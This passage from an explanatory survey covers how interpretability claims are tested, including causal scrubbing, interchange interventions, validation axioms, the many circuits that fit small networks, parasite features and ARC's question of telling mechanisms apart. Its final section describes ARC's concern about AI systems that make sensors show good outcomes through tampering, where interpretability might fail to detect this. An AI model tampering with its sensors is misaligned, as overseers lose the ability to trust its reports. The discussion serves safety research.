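The 2014 paper puts the conditions in the wrong order. It states that almost all systems with a given observational partition have a coarser causal partition. But equality of two images' observed probabilities and equality of their effects are separate equations, so most systems that satisfy the first do not satisfy the second. A later version starts from a given causal partition instead, and inputs with different effects then almost never have equal observed probabilities. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) attributes this version to a 2017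 paper by Chalupka and colleagues. To infer equal effects from equal observed probabilities, an experimenter also has to assume that the equality isn't a coincidence. Chalupka and colleagues note that their argument is close to faithfulness, a standard assumption of this kind in causal inference.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, extend the theorem to effects that consist of many measurements. They also simulated 100 neurons, some of which responded to bars in an image while the rest often fired in a rhythm unrelated to the image. Grouping the recordings by how likely each image was to produce them recovered the correct classes of response, whereas grouping them by appearance would have split each class in two.

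Huang and colleagues extend the theorem to continuous outcomes by dividing the outcome into bins. Two inputs share a causal cell if they give it the same probability of falling in each bin, so inputs whose effects differ only inside a bin merge. (Their informal summary describes the causal partition as the finer one, but their formal theorem makes it the coarser.)

Inside a network, the input is the hidden factor, because it determines both a component's activation and the output. In the two-unit network, the output is always 1 when the spare unit is active but is 1 only a quarter of the time when it is inactive, so the observational partition of the unit's values has two cells. Setting the unit directly does not change the output, so the causal partition has one cell.

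Effects can also cancel in these probabilities. If a network outputs 1 when a differs from b, changing its stored value of a always flips the output, yet the probability of outputting 1 is one half for either value. Interchange interventions detect the effect because they compare outputs for each base input separately.

### What swap tests miss

A swap test can use only the inputs in the data. Suppose b and c are equal in every input in the data, so only 000, 011, 100 and 111 occur. Then b and c divide these inputs into the same cells, and no swap can distinguish a component that carries b from one that carries c. The explanations "M outputs 1 when a or b is 1" and "M outputs 1 when a or c is 1" are both right on all four inputs. On the other four, the first is wrong once and the second three times. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* makes a similar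 objection to causal abstraction, that an explanation can name the wrong cause, pass the test on the inputs used, and then mispredict the output on a new one.

Real-valued features cause a different problem, because almost every input gets its own cell. Causal scrubbing allows a swap only when two inputs have exactly the same feature value. If an input has no match, the procedure replaces its activation with itself, and the claim passes without being tested. Redwood Research tried a version that also allows approximate swaps, but left some conceptual problems with it unresolved.

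Averages can also hide failures. The appendix proves that scrubbing preserves the distribution of the values each step receives. Swapping M's whole inputs within cells therefore leaves its average output at 5/8, whatever the claimed feature. Measuring the loss against correct answers is better, but errors can still cancel. Suppose a network always outputs a, the correct answer is "a differs from b", and someone claims that the output depends only on b. The network is wrong half the time. Swaps within the cells of b make its output random, which is also wrong half the time, so the claim passes the test although b has no effect on the output. Comparing the outputs before and after the swap for each input would reveal that only half of them stay the same.

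In the appendix, Redwood Research defends the use of averages, arguing that part of a network's behaviour may be noise, which an explanation shouldn't have to reproduce. To catch incomplete explanations, it suggests letting an adversary add details to a claim and looking for those that change the result most.

### The same outputs by different steps

An explanation can pass a swap test and still describe the wrong steps, even with every input available and no averaging. For example, a second network could compute M with two other units. The "either" unit is active when at least one of a and b is 1, and the veto unit is active only on 110. The network outputs 1 when the "either" unit is active and the veto unit is not.

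| Inputs | First network (difference, all-ones) | Second network ("either", veto) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 001 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 010, 011, 100, 101 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |

The two networks are extensionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output on every input. Suppose someone explains the second network with the steps of the first, and matches both steps together to the whole layer. Causal scrubbing then swaps the layer's activations among 000, 001 and 110, which all have output 0, and among the four inputs on which a differs from b, which all have output 1. Both this explanation and the correct one pass perfectly. Both also have perfect interchange intervention accuracy, because replacing the whole layer always produces the source input's output.

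The test can expose the mistake if the explanation is more specific. If the explanation matches the difference step to the "either" unit and the all-ones step to the veto unit, scrubbing preserves only 79/112 of outputs, about 71%. Scrubbing still preserves all outputs when the correct steps are matched to the units in the same way. But each unit can compute its value in several ways, and the test does not distinguish between them unless the explanation divides the unit further.

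The appendix acknowledges this limit. It allows researchers to replace any function with another that gives the same output for every input, even a list of all inputs with their outputs. If the behaviour to be explained is the loss of a network that never makes a mistake, they can replace that loss with the constant 0. An explanation in which nothing matters then passes the test.

### Axioms for the intermediate steps

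Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that a test should compare the steps directly. They borrow two tools from program analysis. An abstraction function turns a layer's activations into the explanation's features, much as a probe does, and a concretisation function turns features back into activations. After dividing the network and the explanation into the same number of steps, they require four conditions to hold with probability at least 1 − ε on a random input:

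- **Axiom 1:** when both run from the input up to a given step, the features abstracted from the network's activations equal the explanation's features.
- **Axiom 2:** the same holds for each step alone, starting from the features abstracted from the network's previous activations.
- **Axiom 3:** if the explanation replaces all of the network's steps up to a given one, and a concretisation function passes its features to the remaining layers, the final output is unchanged.
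- **Axiom 4:** the same holds when the explanation replaces only one step.

The first two axioms detect the wrong explanation of the second network. The network's layer has the activations (1, 0) on both 010 and 111, but the explanation's features are (1, 0) on 010 and (0, 1) on 111, so no abstraction function can be right on both inputs. The best one is wrong only on 111, so ε cannot be below 1/8.

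Axioms 3 and 4 do not detect the mistake. A concretisation function can turn the features (0, 0) into the activations (0, 0), and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0). The network then gives the right output on all eight inputs. Palumbo and colleagues criticise causal abstraction and causal scrubbing for relying mainly on comparisons of this kind. Their objection applies more to interchange intervention accuracy than to the full definition of causal abstraction, which also compares intermediate variables.

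The axioms that cover several steps together are needed because errors accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, with no overlap, the features could be wrong on every input by the end. Checking the steps one at a time would still give ε = 0.05.

Counting violations on a set of test inputs gives an estimate of ε, with a standard confidence interval. If 1,000 random inputs produce no violations, the upper end of a 95% interval is about 0.4%. The test requires discrete features and outputs because it checks for exact equality.

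Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer they had trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a list of two-part conditions. Each problem had ten conditions and up to five variables. In their explanation, the first of the network's two blocks reads the conditions, and the second checks them against possible assignments. They interpreted the first block from its attention patterns alone, and fitted decision trees to describe what the second computes.

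Palumbo and colleagues also studied a network trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock. Nanda and colleagues had explained it in 2023 with evidence similar to what Axioms 2 and 4 require, but that evidence does not cover how errors accumulate. Palumbo and colleagues report that both explanations satisfy their four axioms, which they regard as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

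The axioms compare only the inputs and outputs of each step, so if the analyst treats the second network as a single step, its own explanation and the first network's both satisfy all four axioms with no error. The analyst also chooses the abstraction and concretisation functions, and if these are unrestricted, many incompatible explanations can fit the same network.

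## How many internal mechanisms fit the same evidence

Two networks can compute the same function by different steps, and some swap tests accept one network's steps as an explanation of the other. In networks with only a few neurons, researchers can try every candidate explanation and count how many pass these tests.

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. For example, data that record only the sum of two numbers cannot identify either number. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations. An explanation is identifiable if a method's own criteria single it out from all rivals. A rival is an explanation of the same behaviour, judged by the same criteria, that describes different steps or places the same steps in different parts of the network.

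It is easy to build a network whose behaviour has several competing explanations. For example, if we add a second copy of the difference unit to the network that computes M with a difference unit and an all-ones unit, the output can be 1 when any of the three units is active. Only one copy is needed, so three sets of units reproduce M: the all-ones unit with the first copy, the second copy, or both. With k copies of the difference unit, there are 2ᵏ − 1 such sets.

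### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

The circuit-first search deletes some neurons and connections and runs the rest, called a circuit, on its own. If the circuit still computes XOR, the search looks for a cut-off for each neuron that turns its activations into 0s and 1s. Some logical rule, such as "and", must produce each neuron's 0s and 1s from those of the neurons that feed into it. Each consistent set of cut-offs and rules is one interpretation of the circuit.

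The algorithm-first search starts with a formula for XOR, such as "a or b, but not both", and looks for neurons that could hold the results of its intermediate steps. An assignment of steps to neurons passes if interchange interventions on those neurons always have the effect the formula predicts.

Both searches found many explanations, in the main example and in a second network of the same size:

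| | Main example | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR alone | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas tried | 2 | 56 |
| Formulas that fit | 2 | 4 |
| Placements of those formulas | 159 | 12 |

One circuit can have many interpretations because the cut-off that separates a neuron's 0s from its 1s can often be put in several places. In one circuit of the second network, a neuron's activation is lowest when both bits are 1, higher when only one bit is 1, and highest when both are 0. The neuron computes "not both" if the cut-off is between the lowest and middle activations, and "neither" if it is between the middle and highest. Choices like this give that circuit 24 interpretations.

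Part of the count of 24 interpretations comes from requiring every variable to be yes-or-no. A variable with three values would record everything the neuron separates, and "not both" and "neither" each merge a different pair of those values. Some of the interpretations are therefore partial descriptions of the same facts. Allowing variables with more values would still leave different circuits, and different placements of one formula, as competing interpretations.

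Preferring the simplest explanation does not remove the ambiguity either. Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for sparsity still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one.

### Network size, tasks and training

Among networks that compute XOR, Méloux and colleagues found more explanations for larger ones. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network.

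Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpretation.

When networks of a fixed size learned several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. A network with little spare capacity has less room for redundant pathways, so counts from networks trained on a single easy function may overstate how many explanations fit a network that does many things.

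Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of formulas that fitted. Networks with random weights that happened to compute a logical function also had several explanations, so the ambiguity does not come from training.

Nobody can list every circuit in a large network, but searching a small part of the network can be enough to show that more than one circuit reproduces its behaviour. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of 3, to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the behaviour of the small final part. Each of these, combined with the whole of the earlier part, is a circuit for the full network, so the full network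 has at least 3,209. This does not show how many circuits would fit the behaviour of a language model, where circuits usually reproduce behaviour only approximately.

### What agreement on outputs can settle

The circuit-first search compares outputs on inputs close to 0 and 1. Testing other inputs can distinguish circuits that agree on these, but the result depends on which inputs the researcher adds.

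Suppose a network for XOR accepts any real numbers a and b. One part computes A, the distance between a and b. The other computes B, which is a + b when that sum is at most 1, and 2 − a − b otherwise. The network outputs 1 when A + B is above 1/2. Each part can also run alone, outputting 1 when its own value is above 1/2.

| Input (a, b) | Whole network | A alone | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four pairs of bits | XOR | XOR | XOR |
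| (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An input between the training examples favours B, and an input far outside them favours A. Using both inputs rules out both circuits and leaves only the whole network, unsimplified. We can't use the task to choose, because XOR has no correct answer on (1/2, 1/2).

Testing more inputs cannot distinguish mechanisms that agree on every input. No input separates the two copies of the difference unit, and M has only eight possible inputs. Telling such mechanisms apart requires intervening inside the network.

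### Unrestricted maps fit every algorithm

Interchange interventions depend on a map that aligns the network's activations with the algorithm's variables. In practice this map is usually a rotation, which changes the axes used to describe the activations without stretching them.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, examines what happens without this restriction. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, the earlier paper showed that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be any reversible function.

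A simple version of the argument, for finitely many inputs, assumes that the layer gives each input different activations, that the rest of the network can produce each output from infinitely many combinations of activations, and that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs when nobody intervenes. The network that stores a, b and c unchanged and then computes a + b − 2ab + abc meets the first two assumptions. It outputs 1 from the activations (0, 1, t) and 0 from (0, 0, t) for any number t.

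We can then build a map that passes every swap:

1. List all pairs of a base input and a source input. If the two are the same, assign the pair that input's ordinary activations.
2. For every other pair, work out what the algorithm would output after the swap. Assign the pair some unused activations from which the network gives that output.
3. Let the map translate the activations assigned to each pair into two labels, one for the base and one for the source.

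A swap keeps the base label and replaces the source label. Translating the resulting pair back gives the activations that the map assigns to it, so the network always produces the output that the algorithm predicts. Because the map itself encodes the algorithm, the match is no evidence of how the network computes its output.

The third assumption matters only when the base and source are the same input, because the swap then changes nothing. With n equally likely inputs, this happens in 1/n of pairs. A network that has learned nothing can therefore match any algorithm on at least 7/8 of swaps when there are eight inputs, and on at least 99.9% when there are a thousand.

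This map only lists known inputs, so it makes no prediction about new ones. In practice, researchers train a map on some pairs and test it on others, which rules out a list. Success on new inputs is stronger evidence, but it can still mislead, even when the map is linear.

### Parasite features

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 if a sentence has a feminine subject and −1 if it has a masculine one, and the rest of the network does not use this coordinate. The second controls the verb, which is plural ("are") if the coordinate is positive and singular ("is") if it is negative. All the test sentences have singular subjects, so their second coordinate is −1.

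A reversible linear map can read a difference along one direction and write the change along another. A swap then gives

new activations = base + (r · (source − base)) w,

where r is the reading direction, w is the writing direction and r · w = 1. Let r be (1, 0) and w be (1, 1). Swapping a feminine source into a masculine base reads a difference of 2 and moves the activations from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), so the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap moves them from (1, −1) to (−1, −3), and the verb stays singular. Gender appears to control the number of the verb, although it never does so when the network runs normally.

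Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines one direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it cannot amplify a difference. In the example, it can raise the second coordinate from −1 to at most 0, which is not enough to make the verb plural. If the first coordinate were 2 or −2, a rotation could raise the second to 1, so rotations can produce parasite features too.

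Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists when

g/s > (m + t)/(2d).

Here t is the distance along the steering direction beyond which the output is fixed. Ordinary activations reach at most m along that direction and stay at least g away from the thresholds at t and −t. Along the separating direction, the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero, each more than d away, and two inputs of the same class differ by at most s. The map must amplify a difference of 2d between classes into a move of m + t, but the same amplification must keep differences within a class below g.

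The theorem's statement omits the condition that the network must already follow the algorithm on ordinary inputs. Otherwise an exact match is impossible, because swapping a sentence with itself changes nothing. The network in the example does not meet this condition, because the verb after a feminine subject is normally singular. The experiment on gender avoids this problem by training swaps between same-gender subjects to leave the verb preferences unchanged.

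That experiment used Pythia-1b, a small language model, with sentences such as "The woman next to the counter". The maps were rotations followed by a linear change to only two coordinates. After training on 400 pairs, these maps let the subject's gender strongly influence whether the model chose a singular or plural verb in new sentences. They did this better than rotations alone in both Pythia-1b and a second model, Qwen2-1.5b, but only about as well in GPT-2 Medium.

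Nobody would propose gender as the cause of a plural verb, so a parasite there would fool no one. The second experiment concerns a more plausible claim. Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly, and a benchmark for interpretability methods suggests that it might store whether to carry a 1. If so, taking this variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, and putting it into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations cannot find such a variable in this model. The slightly more flexible maps can, but three checks suggest that they found a parasite:

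- The direction that separates sums with a carry from the rest is perpendicular to the direction that changes the answer. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, the two directions line up.
- The same kind of map can make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition does this.
- Removing the two dimensions that the map uses lowers the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions leaves it at about 99.1%.

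With random digits, 45% of additions produce a carry from the units column, so deleting the model's only record of the carry should have done far more damage. Sutter and colleagues note that other parts of a model can compensate for a deletion, so this check is strong evidence but not proof. The model may also store the carry in a non-linear form that these maps cannot find.

The paper offers no method that prevents parasites. It recommends that researchers keep using flexible maps where simple ones fail, and check whether each apparent pathway is parasitic. These checks require some judgement, because the paper has no general definition of when two directions are causally unrelated. In an earlier dispute over a similar point, Makelov and colleagues argued that an intervention is misleading if it reads from a direction with no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful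 representation can partly lie along such directions.

### Findings in networks with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time tested many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. With a 5% false-positive rate, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 positive results.

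Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. Several patterns in its activations correlated significantly with the review's sentiment, and a probe predicted that sentiment better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, which are individually weak. The probe's result is harder to dismiss. Even random weights turn different words into different activations, so beating chance is too low a standard. The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders trained on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and checking whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. For probes,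 this test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

Besides fully randomising the network, researchers can randomise a single block of layers to test whether a finding depends on what that block learned, or examine a partly trained copy to see when the finding appeared.

The broader proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate, like that of a parameter in a statistical model, and to report its uncertainty. The researcher must first state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to score a wrong answer. One of the two networks for M has difference and all-ones units, and the other has "either" and veto units. The steps of either network explain both equally well if the only questions are about outputs on ordinary inputs, but using one network's steps to explain the other gives wrong answers if the questions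 include what happens after swapping a single unit.

The paper separates two reasons why several explanations can fit. In underspecification, the observations are too weak to rule out all but one, as when four tests of M left 16 possible models. The remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed. In overdetermination, the network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, like the two copies of the difference unit. The remedy is to run more tests. For example, switching off one copy on the input 010 has no effect, but switching off both changes the output, which shows that each copy backs up the other.

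Comparing a trained network with a random one helps rule out false discoveries much more than it helps choose between rival explanations. If thousands of circuits reproduce the trained network's behaviour and none reproduces the random network's, the comparison rules out none of them.

### Assumptions and purposes

A researcher who wants a single explanation has to add assumptions. One option is to allow only rotations as alignment maps, which blocks the argument that every algorithm can be matched to every network. This restriction is justified if networks store variables along separate directions, which is the linear representation hypothesis. If they do not, the restriction can cause researchers to miss a variable that the network uses, and it still does not exclude every parasite.

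Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria. Interchange intervention scores usually cover only the variables in the explanation, whereas full causal abstraction also accounts for the rest of the network's internal states. Researchers could likewise have to show that the parts of the network outside a circuit have no effect. This requirement would rule out a circuit that includes only one copy of the difference unit. Méloux and colleagues add that real networks may not satisfy the assumptions needed to guarantee a unique explanation.

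The alternative is to accept several explanations and judge them by how useful they are. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. The comparison holds only for questions on which the explanations agree. Someone who only replaces whole layers of a network for M can use either account of its steps, but editing a single unit requires the correct one.

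### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) address the narrower question of whether two models work in the same way, without describing how they work. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their algorithm needs variants of each model that keep its mechanism. It produces them by altering components that do not contribute to the behaviour, and then compares the models' internal activations:

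1. Make a variant of the first model and a variant of the second.
2. Measure how well a linear function can convert each model's activations into those of its own variant, and the reverse. Do the same for the two models.
3. Record 1 for each model that is at least as close to its own variant as to the other model, and 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat n times, add up the results as s, and report 1 − |s/n − 1|, called the congruity.

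If the models share a mechanism, each comparison should be like a coin toss, so s/n is about 1 and the congruity is near 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0. If a model's own variant is closer in three out of four comparisons, the congruity is 1/2.

This comparison would distinguish the two networks for M. Inputs 000 and 110 produce the same activations in the layer with the difference unit but different activations in the layer with the veto unit. For 010 and 111, the reverse is true. Therefore no function, linear or nonlinear, can convert either layer's activations into the other's.

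Sun and Toneva first tested the method on models whose solutions they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six solutions as transformers, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Models with the same solution had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so the score also reflected how closely two solutions were related.

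They then compared language models on the task of completing a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. Earlier work had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, for unclear reasons. If the method is reliable, a researcher could study a small model and apply the result to a large one.

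A third test compared two tasks within GPT-2, identifying parts of speech and predicting the next word or symbol. The congruity between them was 0.48 overall. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar, but no higher for articles and prepositions.

The theorems relate this comparison to a distance between interpretations, defined by how far apart their sets of implementations are. If D is the distance between the two models' activations, e stands for approximation errors, and L limits how sharply activations can change with the circuit, then

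distance between interpretations ≥ (D − e)/(L + 1).

Very different activations therefore imply different interpretations. The upper bound is weaker. It adds D and some error terms to the spread of each interpretation's implementations (the largest distance between any two of them). A brief, abstract interpretation has many different implementations, so its spread is large. The theorem then may not show that two models' interpretations are close, even if their activations are identical.

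The method also avoids only part of the identifiability problem. A researcher does not have to name the algorithm, but must still know which components are safe to alter. Sun and Toneva worked this out from circuits that other researchers had found for the sentences about John and Mary, and from a circuit they identified themselves for parts of speech. If many circuits fit equally well, the choice of circuit affects which variants count as having the same mechanism.

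### When telling mechanisms apart takes too much computation

In all these cases, the evidence does not distinguish between the rival explanations, and more computing time would not change that. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a post by the AI safety group Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers a different limit. It asks whether two mechanisms could be clearly different and still be impossible to tell apart in a reasonable time, even with all the relevant information available.

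Its closest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, one picks a random number a below n and checks whether aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for some choice of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice.

Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons. A number n passes for every a exactly when no prime divides n more than once and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime p that divides n. The post omits the condition on repeated primes, without which 9 would count. If n is prime, the only such p is n itself, so both conditions hold automatically. The smallest Carmichael number, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, passes because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

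A random number that passes the Fermat primality test is almost always prime. But someone who searches for a number that passes and also has some property that is rare among primes may find a Carmichael number, which is composite.

ARC worries about a similar failure in AI systems that choose actions by predicting what sensors will show. The sensors could show a good outcome because the outcome is good, or because someone has tampered with them. If no efficient algorithm can tell these two cases apart, training cannot teach a model to report which one it is predicting. Interpretability would fail for the same reason, even if researchers understood the model well in other respects.

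Efficient algorithms exist for testing whether a number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test looks for a number whose square leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. If n is an odd prime, only numbers that themselves leave remainder 1 or n − 1 have this property. But 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 has this property for n = 561, and 561 cannot be prime.

The post identifies no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that known methods cannot efficiently separate. It still gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. The claim would cover every possible computation, and it is hard to search for counterexamples without an exact definition of a distinct mechanism. Even if an efficient test exists, it may be hard to find. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test for primes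 for many years before anyone found a fast test that also works on Carmichael numbers, and nobody has an automatic way to derive the second test from the first.
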